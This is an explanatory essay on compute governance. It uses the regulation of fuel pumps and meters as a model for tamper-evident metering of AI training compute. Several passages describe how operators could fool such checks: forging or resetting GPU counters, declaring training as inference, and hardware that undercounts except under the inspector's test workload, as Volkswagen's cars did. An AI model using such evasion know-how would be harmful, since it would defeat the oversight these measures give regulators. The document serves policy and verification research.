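# What the regulation of commercial meters teaches about tamper-evident monitoring of AI compute

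## How commercial meters are regulated and why AI compute might be metered

Legal metrology is the body of law and official practice that makes measurements trustworthy when trade, tax or regulation depends on them. It covers instruments such as fuel pumps, shop scales, taximeters and electricity meters. Usually one party to a transaction owns the instrument and the other has to rely on its reading. A driver, for example, has no practical way to check how much petrol went into the tank. So governments regulate the instrument from its design to its removal from service, and send officials to test it.

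The *Weights and Measures Economic Index*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the value of American goods and services sold by weight or measure, or subject to official price checks, at $12 trillion in 2022, or 45% of GDP. About half of that is non-food retail, much of which is presumably counted because of price checks at the till and has little to do with meters. Petroleum products alone account for $882 billion.

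AI policy has a similar problem. Some laws and treaty proposals impose duties based on how much computing goes into an AI model, and the company or state that did the computing is best placed to know that amount.

### The rule books

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body founded in 1955, writes model regulations for measuring instruments. It had 64 member states in May 2024. It cannot impose its texts on them, but they often adopt them into national law. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive sets common requirements for about ten kinds of instrument, so a meter approved under it is lawful in every EU member state.

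*Specifications, Tolerances, and Other Technical Requirements for Weighing and Measuring Devices* (Baucom, Benham and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the American rule book, which inspectors know as NIST Handbook 44. The National Council on Weights and Measures (NCWM) votes on amendments every July, with input from state officials and manufacturers, and the states then adopt the text. The handbook's stated purpose is to eliminate devices that read falsely, do not hold their adjustment, or make fraud easy, so a pump can break the rules even when it reads correctly.

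Many new requirements in Handbook 44 apply only to equipment that enters service after a set date, because banning every older pump at once would cause needless hardship. Any new rule about chips would raise the same problem for chips already installed.

### The legal life of a fuel pump

The manufacturer of an American fuel pump first submits a prototype for type approval (called "type evaluation" in the US), the official examination a design must pass before units of it may go into use. Most US states require this approval before sale, according to NIST's *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers*. A design that passes gets a certificate, and the pumps carry its number. The Washington State Department of Agriculture (WSDA) orders pumps without a certificate out of service.

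NIST's *EPO No. 21 Retail Motor-Fuel Dispensers Single, Dual, and Multi-Product (Except Blenders)* (2025), the procedure that inspectors follow on site, lists the design rules for fuel pumps with the matching paragraphs of Handbook 44. After each sale, an interlock must block the next one until the display has returned to zero. Metered fuel must have no way out except the customer's hose. The pump must keep a running total that nobody can reset. It must be impossible to change the calibration without breaking a seal or leaving an electronic record.

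Type approval covers only a meter's design. Meter verification is an official test of an individual meter, such as a fuel pump on a forecourt, to check that it matches the approved design. NCWM's *Conformity Assessment* describes initial verification, the first official inspection of a newly installed device, as a check that production units still comply with Handbook 44 and that the certificate still describes them correctly.

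The inspector tests the pump by comparing its display with the amount of fuel it delivers into a metal test measure, typically of five gallons. The inspector levels the measure and wets it, because a dry one would hold back a film of fuel, then runs fuel into it at full flow and reads the scale in its neck at eye height. The inspector repeats the test at slow flow, and reruns any test whose result falls near the legal limit. The inspector also checks that the price, volume and receipt agree.

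For a pump already in use, the error limit in either direction is one cubic inch plus one more for each gallon, or six cubic inches on a five-gallon test. The limit for a newly installed pump is half that. Five US gallons are 1,155 cubic inches, so the limits are about 0.5% and 0.26%. The international term for this limit is "maximum permissible error", and the American term is "tolerance".

The pump test therefore depends on the accuracy of the inspector's can. Before the test, the inspector must confirm that the can has a valid calibration certificate and intact seals. NIST's *Handbook 130* (2026), which contains a model law on weights and measures for the states, requires officials to check field standards like the can before first use and then annually or as often as the state's director thinks necessary. Field standards are traced to the state's reference standards, and those to the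 national ones, with a documented comparison at each step.

Once the pump has passed, the inspector seals it to protect the sealable parameters, which are the settings that can change the meter's reading. On a mechanical pump, the inspector puts a physical seal on the adjusting mechanism. An electronic pump may instead have an audit trail that records changes to the settings, and the inspector notes its current state so that the next inspector can compare. A dated sticker from the state office shows drivers that the pump has passed.

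Inspectors keep testing a pump for as long as it is in use. The model law requires the state to test commercial devices but fixes no interval for pumps. On a repeat visit, the inspector looks for missing seals and signs that someone has misused the adjustments, and measures again. After testing everything at the site, the inspector reviews the results together, because the owner must set each pump as close to zero error as practicable and the errors may not run predominantly in the owner's favour. A station with twelve pumps that each deliver five cubic inches short on the five-gallon test would break these rules, even though every pump is within its limit.

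Drivers provide a second check, since anyone who suspects a short delivery can complain to the state or local weights and measures office, which has the power to investigate. Under the model law, the office's officials may enter commercial premises during business hours. They need consent or a search warrant to enter premises that are closed to the public, as most data centres would be.

An inspector who finds a pump incorrect rejects it and tags it. The state can order the owner to correct, replace or remove it, and can seize it if the owner misses the deadline or uses it regardless. The state can also issue an immediate stop-use order, or take the pump as evidence without a warrant. Having an incorrect device in commercial use is an offence, and so is removing a seal without written permission. The model law provides criminal penalties as well as civil penalties for first, second and third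 violations, and leaves each state to set the civil amounts. In California, a registered service agency or an official sealer must test a repaired pump and place it back in service.

### What AI compute is and why rules refer to it

Developers train an AI model by processing very large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them. They do this on accelerators, which are chips made for the arithmetic of AI training and use. The usual kind is the data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's well-known H100, which has 80 billion transistors. A data centre houses these chips along with their power supply, cooling and network links. A single training run for one of the most advanced models uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators linked together.

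Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Rules use both FLOP, which measure a total, like gallons, and FLOP per second, which measure a rate, like gallons per minute. A 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At its full theoretical rate, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A real run would take longer, since no run keeps every chip fully busy. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of 10^25.

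*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the case for regulating AI through compute. Large training runs need a great deal of equipment and electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can control who gets them. Operations can be counted, so a law can limit their number. Training data, algorithms and finished models lack this combination of properties. The weakness of this approach is that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what regulators care about. Ansari cites critics who consider the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing, and therefore expect fixed thresholds to fail.

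The best-known threshold is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, in addition to the duties that apply to any general-purpose model. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but gives no formula for doing so. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that pace, a threshold equal to the largest training run today would be about a sixteenth of the largest run two years from now.

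Elsewhere the rules are looser. A new order revoked the US order in January 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Proposed treaties go further than any of these laws, and some would set hard caps on FLOP.

All such rules need a number that someone other than the developer can trust. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run. A weights and measures office in the same position would receive each gas station's own count of gallons sold and have no test measure for checking the pumps.

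The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power that could form the basis of a compute meter. But engineers added them for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest of the proposed designs against an operator who wants to cheat. Purpose-built metering on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

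A fuel station owner has an incentive to make the pump's meter read high, whereas an AI developer near a legal threshold would want a compute meter to read low, as a household does with its electricity meter.

### Tampering and the two kinds of verification

Three terms for protection against interference are easy to confuse. A tamper-evident object is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. For example, the lid of a jam jar pops up once someone has opened it, though it doesn't stop anyone from opening it. A tamper-resistant object is built to be difficult to interfere with, like a good safe, but a thief who learns the safe's combination may leave no sign. A tamper-responding object reacts to interference, as some cash boxes do by spraying the banknotes with dye when a robber forces them open.

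One pump can have all three kinds of protection. A seal protects the calibration. To prevent theft of payment details from the card-reader compartment, NIST accepts either a lock or electronics that sound an alarm or disable the pump when someone breaks in. Designers of AI hardware have a similar choice. One proposal in Ansari's survey puts a monitoring processor in an enclosure that erases its secret keys, and may permanently blow fuses in the chip, when it detects an intrusion. Ansari nonetheless argues that tamper-evidence should be the standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A state with a specialised chip laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a few chips, and the realistic goal is to ensure that doing so leaves evidence.

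"Verification" can be confusing because metrologists and arms controllers use the word differently. In NIST's model law, it means the formal evaluation of a device against its specifications and tolerances, or meter verification. In writing on treaties and AI regulation, it usually means compliance verification, which is checking whether a licence holder or treaty party keeps the rules. An operator can break the rules even if its meter passes verification. An accurate, sealed fuel pump provides no evidence about fuel that the station sells without using the pump, just as an accurate counter on one accelerator provides no evidence about accelerators that the operator never declared.

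Most steps in the pump's life could have a counterpart in computing. Some of the counterparts below come from proposals in Ansari's survey, and others apply the pump procedure to computing.

| Part of the system | On a fuel pump | Possible counterpart for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Gallons delivered | FLOP performed |
| Type approval | Examination of a prototype | Examination of an accelerator's counting circuits and firmware before sale |
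| Meter verification | Delivery into a calibrated test measure | A workload of known size, compared with the chip's count |
| Maximum permissible error | Six cubic inches on five gallons for a pump in use | A legal limit on the gap between counted and actual FLOP |
| Running total | Totalizer that nobody can reset | Operation count that the operator cannot reset |
| Seal | Seal on the adjusting mechanism | Tamper-evident enclosure around the chip or its meter |
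| Audit trail | Record of calibration changes | Record of changes to firmware and metering settings |
| Retests and complaints | Repeat visits; reports from drivers | Data-centre inspections; reports from staff or other states |
| Removal from use | Rejection tag, stop-use order, seizure | Suspended licence, or a chip that slows down when its licence expires |

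## What quantity to measure and how accurately

A regulated meter needs a defined quantity, a unit, a reference to test it against and a maximum permissible error. A US fuel pump, for example, measures the volume delivered in gallons. Inspectors check it against a test measure and allow an error of up to about 0.5% (six cubic inches on five gallons).

NIST's *Liquid-Measuring Devices* (2025), the part of Handbook 44 that covers fuel pumps, adds rules that make test results comparable. The inspector must test with the fuel that the pump sells or a liquid with similar physical properties. If the inspector repeats a test at the same flow rate, the results may differ by at most 40% of the permissible error, or 2.4 cubic inches on five gallons. A pump that delivers five cubic inches too much in one test and five too little in the next therefore fails, even though each error is permissible on its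 own.

Even "volume" needs a definition, because fuel expands as it warms. Some wholesale meters convert the volume to what it would be at 60°F, and their displays and records must show that the volume has been adjusted. The permissible error depends on the use, from 0.3% for large-capacity fuel meters to 1% for devices that deliver less than a gallon a minute.

For compute, the FLOP is an obvious unit, but the quantity, the reference and the permissible error are all open to argument.

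### Choosing the quantity

Thresholds such as the EU's apply to the compute used for one model, but a chip runs whatever work its operator gives it. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists which operations count toward a model's total. It includes all the computing that adjusted the model's parameters (its internal numbers) or generated private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The annex excludes safety tests, experiments that only informed the staff, the training of auxiliary models, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

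A counter on the chip would add all of these together to give a gross total. The developer would need other records to justify each deduction.

The gross figure depends on the convention for counting operations, because accelerators can work in number formats of different precision. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100's peak rate as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit could double the FLOP count with the same chips in the same time.

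Chips also pad matrices, the tables of numbers they multiply, to fit fixed block sizes. Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2–3% to the necessary operations on average for large matrices of convenient dimensions, and more than 50% for some small ones. As with warm fuel, a rule would have to choose between two defensible figures, the number of operations the calculation required and the number the chip performed.

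Accelerator-hours are easier to count. Cloud providers already record them for billing, as Ansari notes, and an inspector could check them roughly by counting chips and days. But an H100 can perform about three times as many 16-bit operations in an hour as its predecessor, the A100, and an idle hour counts the same as a busy one. Accelerator-hours are mainly useful for setting an upper bound on the number of operations, since no chip can exceed its peak rate.

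One advantage of measuring energy is that most data centres already buy electricity through a regulated meter. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day. To convert kilowatt-hours into FLOP, an inspector would need to know how many operations the site performs per kilowatt-hour, which varies with the chip, the number format and the cooling. An inspector also cannot tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector who tried to judge this from power use would be wrong.

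Some proposed treaties would restrict training but not the use of finished models (called inference), so the type of work matters too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who declares that 80% of a data centre does inference and 20% does training, when the whole site is working on one training run. This lie understates the training compute fivefold, and an accurate count of the site's operations would not expose it.

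However, the type of work is a category with no unit, so its "permissible error" would have to be a rate of misclassification. The type of work also fits the EU definition poorly, because a chip that generates synthetic training data is doing inference, but the Commission counts those operations towards training.

No single quantity seems sufficient. A rule on training compute probably needs both a FLOP count and evidence of what the operations were for. Accelerator-hours and energy are most useful as cross-checks.

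### A test measure for compute

The easiest part to supply is the reference, a calculation with a known number of operations. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. For two square matrices with 16,384 rows each, that is about 8.8 trillion operations, which an H100 at its full 16-bit rate would finish in about nine milliseconds. An inspector could have the chip repeat the calculation for several minutes and compare the chip's count with the known total.

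This reference is more exact than any metal measuring can. Pedersen and colleagues could predict the number of operations, including padding, to within 1,000 for one family of Nvidia's matrix routines. The inspector needs only a trustworthy clock and some assurance that the chip did the work, rather than a chain of calibrations back to a national standard.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get that assurance. The inspector sends matrices built from fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and sets a time limit for returning it. Checking the answer takes far less work than producing it, because the inspector can test random combinations of its rows and columns. Monfared and colleagues present these timings as rough indicators of use and do not claim that they would hold up against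 every adversary.

As in the fuel-pump rule about the test liquid, the test workload should resemble the chip's real workload. A test in 16-bit arithmetic on large matrices gives little information about a meter's error on 8-bit arithmetic or small matrices.

### Where to take the count

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. One, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. If the allowance reaches zero before the operator gets a new licence, the block disables an essential piece of the chip's logic, which makes the design more like a prepaid electricity meter than a fuel pump.

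A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Having many blocks provides redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them all.

Another design puts the meter in a guarantee processor, a small, separate processor that monitors the instructions and data passing between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure would protect it from physical tampering. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much monitoring all the traffic would reduce speed.

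Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network card, which handles traffic between servers. They also explain how the processor could attribute compute to one model across many chips. A simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the chips performed only 3,000 operations.

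To avoid this, each processor keeps a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the list of counts to everything it sends. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. For a million chips the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. The method may miss work on data that a chip generated but never sent on, such as failed attempts at synthetic training examples. The Commission would count that work.

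Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because it could contain the results of an earlier, uncounted run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for such data or that the system delay its entry. If each run were capped at 10^26 FLOP and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer chaining runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

All of this assumes that each guarantee processor has a count of the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could read this count from the chip's performance counters, calculate it from the code the chip runs, or estimate it from power use. So a guarantee processor would make the count harder to falsify and easier to attribute to a model, but the count would be no more accurate than its source.

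The remaining design in Ansari's comparison, and the cheapest, uses the existing performance counters directly. According to Monfared and colleagues, anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and even the H100 has no sealed log. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies in the near term, and guarantee processors for treaties.

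The counters are also the only design of the three in use. As of April 2026, Ansari reported no functional prototype of purpose-built metering on a chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor, but it measures power and does not count operations.

An inspector could instead measure from outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current probe that the inspector owns and attaches to the power supply of a single GPU, while the operator keeps full control of the GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses 23.4 hours of current recordings from 62 runs. Every AI workload in that set used the same small model, with 168 million parameters, so none came close to the scale of a frontier training run. Probes like these can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but they can't yet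 serve as FLOP meters.

### How accurate the readings are

Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia tested how well the company's counters measure utilisation, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. They estimated it by multiplying the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units were busy by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 random matrix multiplications for five minutes each and compared the estimates with the true utilisation. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, mostly because of padding. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every combination were within two points of the true value.

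These are percentage points of the chip's peak rate. If utilisation is 40%, an error of two points changes the FLOP total by 5%. A counter of busy cycles also does not show the number format, and 40% utilisation means twice as many operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A compute meter built this way would have to record the format too.

Results from ordinary use were less consistent. Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the utilisation that training software reported for 608 real jobs on a commercial cluster. The overall averages were 25.0% and 25.1%, but on individual jobs the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical reading. The correlation between them was 0.53, rising to 0.78 after the researchers excluded 82 jobs whose software had miscounted. For one job on 288 GPUs, with an unusual model architecture, the software had overstated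 the number of operations about threefold.

The 6.2-point difference shows how far two reasonable methods can disagree when nobody has a test measure. It is not the counters' error, because neither figure was a reference and the researchers traced the largest gaps to the software. The two methods agreed more closely on large jobs, with an average gap below five points for every group that used at least 768 GPUs.

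*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, trained to identify the type of work a GPU is doing. It uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. The method relies on the fact that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Training requires a second pass through the model to calculate adjustments, and this pass takes about twice as much computing as the first.

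The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including 421 disguised training runs. Overall, the classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the samples that were not training. At that rate, a data centre with 20,000 accelerators running only inference would have about 600 wrongly flagged at any moment, so a regulator would have to combine readings over time and across chips before acting. Accuracy drops when an operator disguises training in a way that is new to the classifier.

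All these results assume that the readings are genuine, which would require protected hardware and signed readings. Genuine readings can still be wrong if the power sensor is inaccurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's readings for 49 workloads on one desktop computer. Because the plug measures the whole computer, it can confirm that the two readings rise and fall together, but it cannot be used to calibrate the GPU's sensor.

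The closest thing to a legal error limit is in the Commission's guidelines, which let developers estimate training compute by any method if the estimate is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. Developers must document their method and assumptions. The Commission chose a wide margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. In percentage terms, the margin is about 60 times as wide as a fuel pump's, and developers themselves judge whether their estimates meet it.

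The Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak rate and their utilisation. The second, for large language models of the standard "dense" design, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and by six. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the result is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An inspector who knew the number of parameters and tokens could use the second method to check a compute figure obtained from the hardware.

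Either method can miss the 30% margin even when used honestly. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for 370,000 hours on H100s and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 25%, the average that Pedersen and colleagues found, the estimate would be half as large. Formulas that count operations from a model's design can go wrong with new designs, as in the threefold error above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

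### A 90-day training run

Suppose that a treaty or licence caps a training run at 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator uses 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. By the Commission's hardware formula, the total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The reading is 11% below the cap. Whether it proves compliance depends on its error.

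| Error in the total | Equivalent error in utilisation | Possible true total (10^25 FLOP) | Does the reading settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the Commission's margin | 12 points | 4.4 to 8.1 | No |
| 15.5% | 6.2 points, the average gap on 608 real jobs | 5.3 to 7.2 | No |
| 12.5% | 5 points | 5.4 to 7.0 | Only just |
| 5% | 2 points, typical of corrected counters in controlled tests | 5.9 to 6.5 | Yes |

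Existing counters can therefore reach the necessary accuracy under controlled conditions, but Pedersen and colleagues' comparison does not show that they reach it in ordinary use. Counter accuracy would not matter for a much smaller cluster. Even at their peak rate, 4,000 of these chips could perform only about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so an inspector would only need to confirm the number of chips.

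An inaccurate meter also limits how long an honest operator can train. With a 30% error, any reading between about 5.4 and 10 × 10^25 leaves it unclear whether the operator has exceeded the cap. An operator who wanted to prove compliance would have to stop when the reading reached about 5.4 × 10^25, after 78 days. With a 5% error, the operator could train for 96 days, close to the 101 days that the cap allows.

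How accurate a measurement must be depends on what happens at the limit. At the current pace of growth in frontier training compute, a 30% error equals roughly ten weeks of growth. That may be tolerable for a threshold that only triggers extra duties, as in the EU. A hard cap gives operators a reason to go right up to the limit, so it would need an error closer to 5%, which is still ten times the error allowed for a fuel pump.

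The permitted error could be larger for a single chip than for a whole site. If each of 20,000 chips had an independent random error of about 5%, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.04% in the total. But an error shared by every chip of the same design would not cancel out. Inspectors would therefore need a strict limit on the average error across the site, similar to the rule that a station's pumps may not err predominantly in the owner's favour.

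## How metered parties have cheated and how they were caught

A meter that reads wrongly is usually out of adjustment. *Scales, Gas Pumps*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, reported that 95% of weights and measures violations in Los Angeles County were unintentional. One county inspector said that eight out of ten bad scales favoured the buyer, so some shopkeepers welcomed his visits. Cheating is rarer, but it can cost customers far more, and a cheat has an incentive to make the meter read correctly during an inspection.

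### Telling fraud from error

Errors that consistently favour whoever controls the meter can suggest fraud, because honest errors fall in both directions. A whole station of fuel pumps that deliver slightly short may be evidence of cheating, even though one such pump is not. If each of twelve pumps were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that ten or more would favour the owner would be 79 in 4,096, or about 2%.

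The American rule against errors that run predominantly in the owner's favour uses this pattern and doesn't require proof of intent. NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026) applies the rule to all the equipment at a site as a whole and also to each type, so a shop can't offset pumps that short-change customers with scales that err in their favour. The Los Angeles Times noted in the 1985 article that California prosecutors likewise had to prove only that a merchant had measured inaccurately.

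The same test would be much more sensitive on accelerators because there are so many of them. Among 20,000 chips with independent errors, chance alone would make 51% or more err in the operator's favor only about once in 400 times. But chips of the same design can share an error, so a lopsided result would not prove that the operator had tampered, though it would justify an order to correct the meters, as it does for pumps.

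A Texas case shows how hard the two sides may fight over whether a meter's errors amount to fraud. The state's agriculture commissioner, who then regulated fuel pumps, learned that the pumps of Petroleum Wholesale, the owner of the SunMart stores, routinely failed inspections. In the eight-week trial that followed, the state's lawyers gave jurors 48 boxes of receipts covering 727,339 sales and about 5.8 million gallons of fuel (Claims Journal, 2010). The jury awarded $30 million. The ABA Journal's *Texas Jury Awards $30M in Case Over Miscalibrated Gas Pumps* puts the number of pumps at 985. It reports that the company denied wrongdoing and that its general counsel complained that the jury had "disregarded tolerances, long recognized by law".

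A meter's owner is not entitled to exploit the permissible error. The temptation to do so would be greater for compute, since the margins under discussion are wider. In the earlier example of 20,000 accelerators and a cap of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator could legally train for 101 days. If the meters read 5% low, the operator could train for about 107 days before the reading reached the cap. If they read 30% low, the margin the European Commission allows for estimates, the operator could train for about 145 days.

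Some sellers cheat without tampering with the meter. The Los Angeles Times article mentions a $198,800 judgment against a company called Target Enterprises for, among other things, selling leaded fuel as unleaded and regular as premium. It also describes an undercover inspector buying jumbo shrimp at $13 a pound from a clerk who weighed the plastic bag with the shrimp, adding 52 cents to the bill. The clerk said his boss had told him to do it. A test of the pump or the scale would have found nothing wrong in either case. Likewise, a test of a compute meter would find nothing wrong if a developer declared a training run as inference.

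### Which way the owner wants the meter to read

Taxi drivers and fuel sellers gain when the meter reads high, but a compute operator under a cap gains when it reads low, as a household does. A lorry driver who wants to drive longer than the law allows also gains if the tachograph, which records driving time, reads low, and a carmaker gains from a low reading in an emissions test.

Inspectors tend to be strictest about the errors that do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering* reports that inspectors in Ventura County, next to Los Angeles, closed any pump that delivered too little until the owner had repaired it, but only notified the station if a pump delivered too much, because no law forbids giving fuel away. A compute regulator would need the opposite priority and focus on meters that understate the operator's FLOP, because nobody at the site has a reason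 to report them. A meter that overstates FLOP mainly hurts the operator, who will presumably ask for a repair.

Whether a meter reads high or low also determines who loses, and so who might notice. A customer overcharged by a fuel pump is standing next to it, watching the display. An electricity meter that reads low cheats the utility, which can't see inside the customer's home but does know how much electricity it sent into the neighbourhood. It can compare the supply to a line with the total of all the meter readings on that line. Wires lose some energy, so a small gap is normal, but a large or growing one points to theft or faulty meters.

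Under a compute cap, the loser is the public, or another state. Neither receives a bill or a delivery that it could check.

Rented computing is a partial exception. A cloud provider that charges by the accelerator-hour wants the recorded hours to be high, while a customer near a legal limit wants them to be low. If the bill and the regulatory report had to come from the same record, each party would have a reason to object to an error that favoured the other. The two could still collude by keeping one record for billing and another for the regulator. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no counterparty.

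### The Los Angeles fuel pumps

In 1995, drivers began to complain that stations owned by Mepco Oil, in Los Angeles and Orange counties, had cheated them. The stations sold Arco, Shell and other brands. County inspectors ran their standard five- or ten-gallon tests. The pumps passed, but the complaints continued.

Investigators then spent months on undercover work and further tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps* reports that, according to prosecutors, the pumps were accurate at five and ten gallons but delivered 7% to 25% less fuel than displayed when investigators pumped random amounts. The legal limit was about 0.5%. Prosecutors accused four men, two of them Mepco employees, of illegally reprogramming the computer chips that controlled 140 pumps at 12 stations.

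The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up*, from November 1998, reports that one gallon was also among the amounts at which the pumps were accurate. County officials believed the scheme was designed to fool their inspectors, who routinely tested those amounts. The article says the scheme was believed to be the first computer-aided fuel fraud in the United States.

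Prosecutors estimated that drivers had lost about $1 million. The average loss was about $1, which implies roughly a million short sales. The total comes to about $83,000 for each of the 12 stations over roughly a year. In 1985, an inspector estimated that ordinary pump errors cost $500 to $1,000 per station per year. Prices changed in between, but the fraud evidently cost customers around a hundred times as much as honest error.

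Mepco and its president settled a civil suit in October 1998 for $640,000, without admitting liability. The money covered penalties, the cost of the investigation and training for similar inspections. The criminal charges included conspiracy and grand theft. By June 1999, one of the four defendants had been arraigned and the other three were about to be. The newspaper accounts don't report a verdict, so the account of who altered the pumps is still only the prosecution's allegation. Because they don't mention the pumps' seals either, it is unclear whether examining the seals carefully would have exposed what the fuel tests missed.

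Soon after the arrests, reporters from the Los Angeles Times tested pumps at 15 stations in Ventura County, but their test could not have detected the fraud that prompted it. They pumped one gallon at each station into a certified measure, and one gallon was among the amounts at which the Mepco pumps were accurate. Eight delivered exactly a gallon, four slightly less and three slightly more, about what honest error would produce. The newspaper concluded that there was no sign of tampering.

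Drivers who complained had only a rough idea of how much fuel they should have received. Philip Livesey, who ran the county's device inspections, described a typical call from someone who always refuels at a quarter full and always needs 12 gallons, until one day the pump shows 13. Milder fraud would have prompted the same complaint, since a pump delivering 7% short would show 12.9 gallons when the driver received 12. Livesey said that an inexact fuel gauge sometimes causes such a discrepancy. A pump delivering 25% short would show 16 gallons, which is harder to blame on the gauge and may be more than the tank can hold.

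Very few of the cheated drivers could have called to complain. Los Angeles County received about 600 calls a year about fuel stations and Orange County about 150. Even if all those calls had been about Mepco, there would have been fewer than one for every thousand short-measured sales. The complaints worked because they were concentrated on one company. Los Angeles County had nearly 52,000 pumps, so at the usual rate 140 pumps would prompt one or two calls a year. A few dozen about the same company's stations would have stood out.

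Complaints are still a noisy signal. *A measure of good news?*, published in 2012 by Los Angeles County supervisor Zev Yaroslavsky, quotes an official who saw complaints rise by about 150% when fuel prices jumped. Presumably most of the extra callers were paying more attention, not being cheated more often. Callers also have little to gain. The county's officials could penalise a station but could not recover a driver's money. CSP Daily News, a fuel-industry outlet, described a Michigan case in which a station operator pleaded guilty to manipulating pumps in 2004 and 2005. As part of the sentence, stations chosen by the prosecutor were to sell fuel at 50 cents or $1 below the usual price for several days, a discount open to any driver who turned up, whether or not they had been cheated.

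### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen wanted its cars to produce low emissions readings. A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, to sell a new model in the United States, just as a meter needs type approval. To get one, the carmaker submits emissions results from a published test procedure. It must also describe and justify every part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature to change how the emission controls work. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the vehicle from damage, is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. The statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department sets out these rules.

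Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that could recognise an emissions test. The cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides during the test but, according to Good Morning America, emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road.

The official instruments measured emissions correctly, but Volkswagen had programmed its cars to emit less during tests. The equivalent for compute would be an accelerator that counts correctly when it detects the inspector's workload and undercounts otherwise. Making the test workload more accurate would not reveal this.

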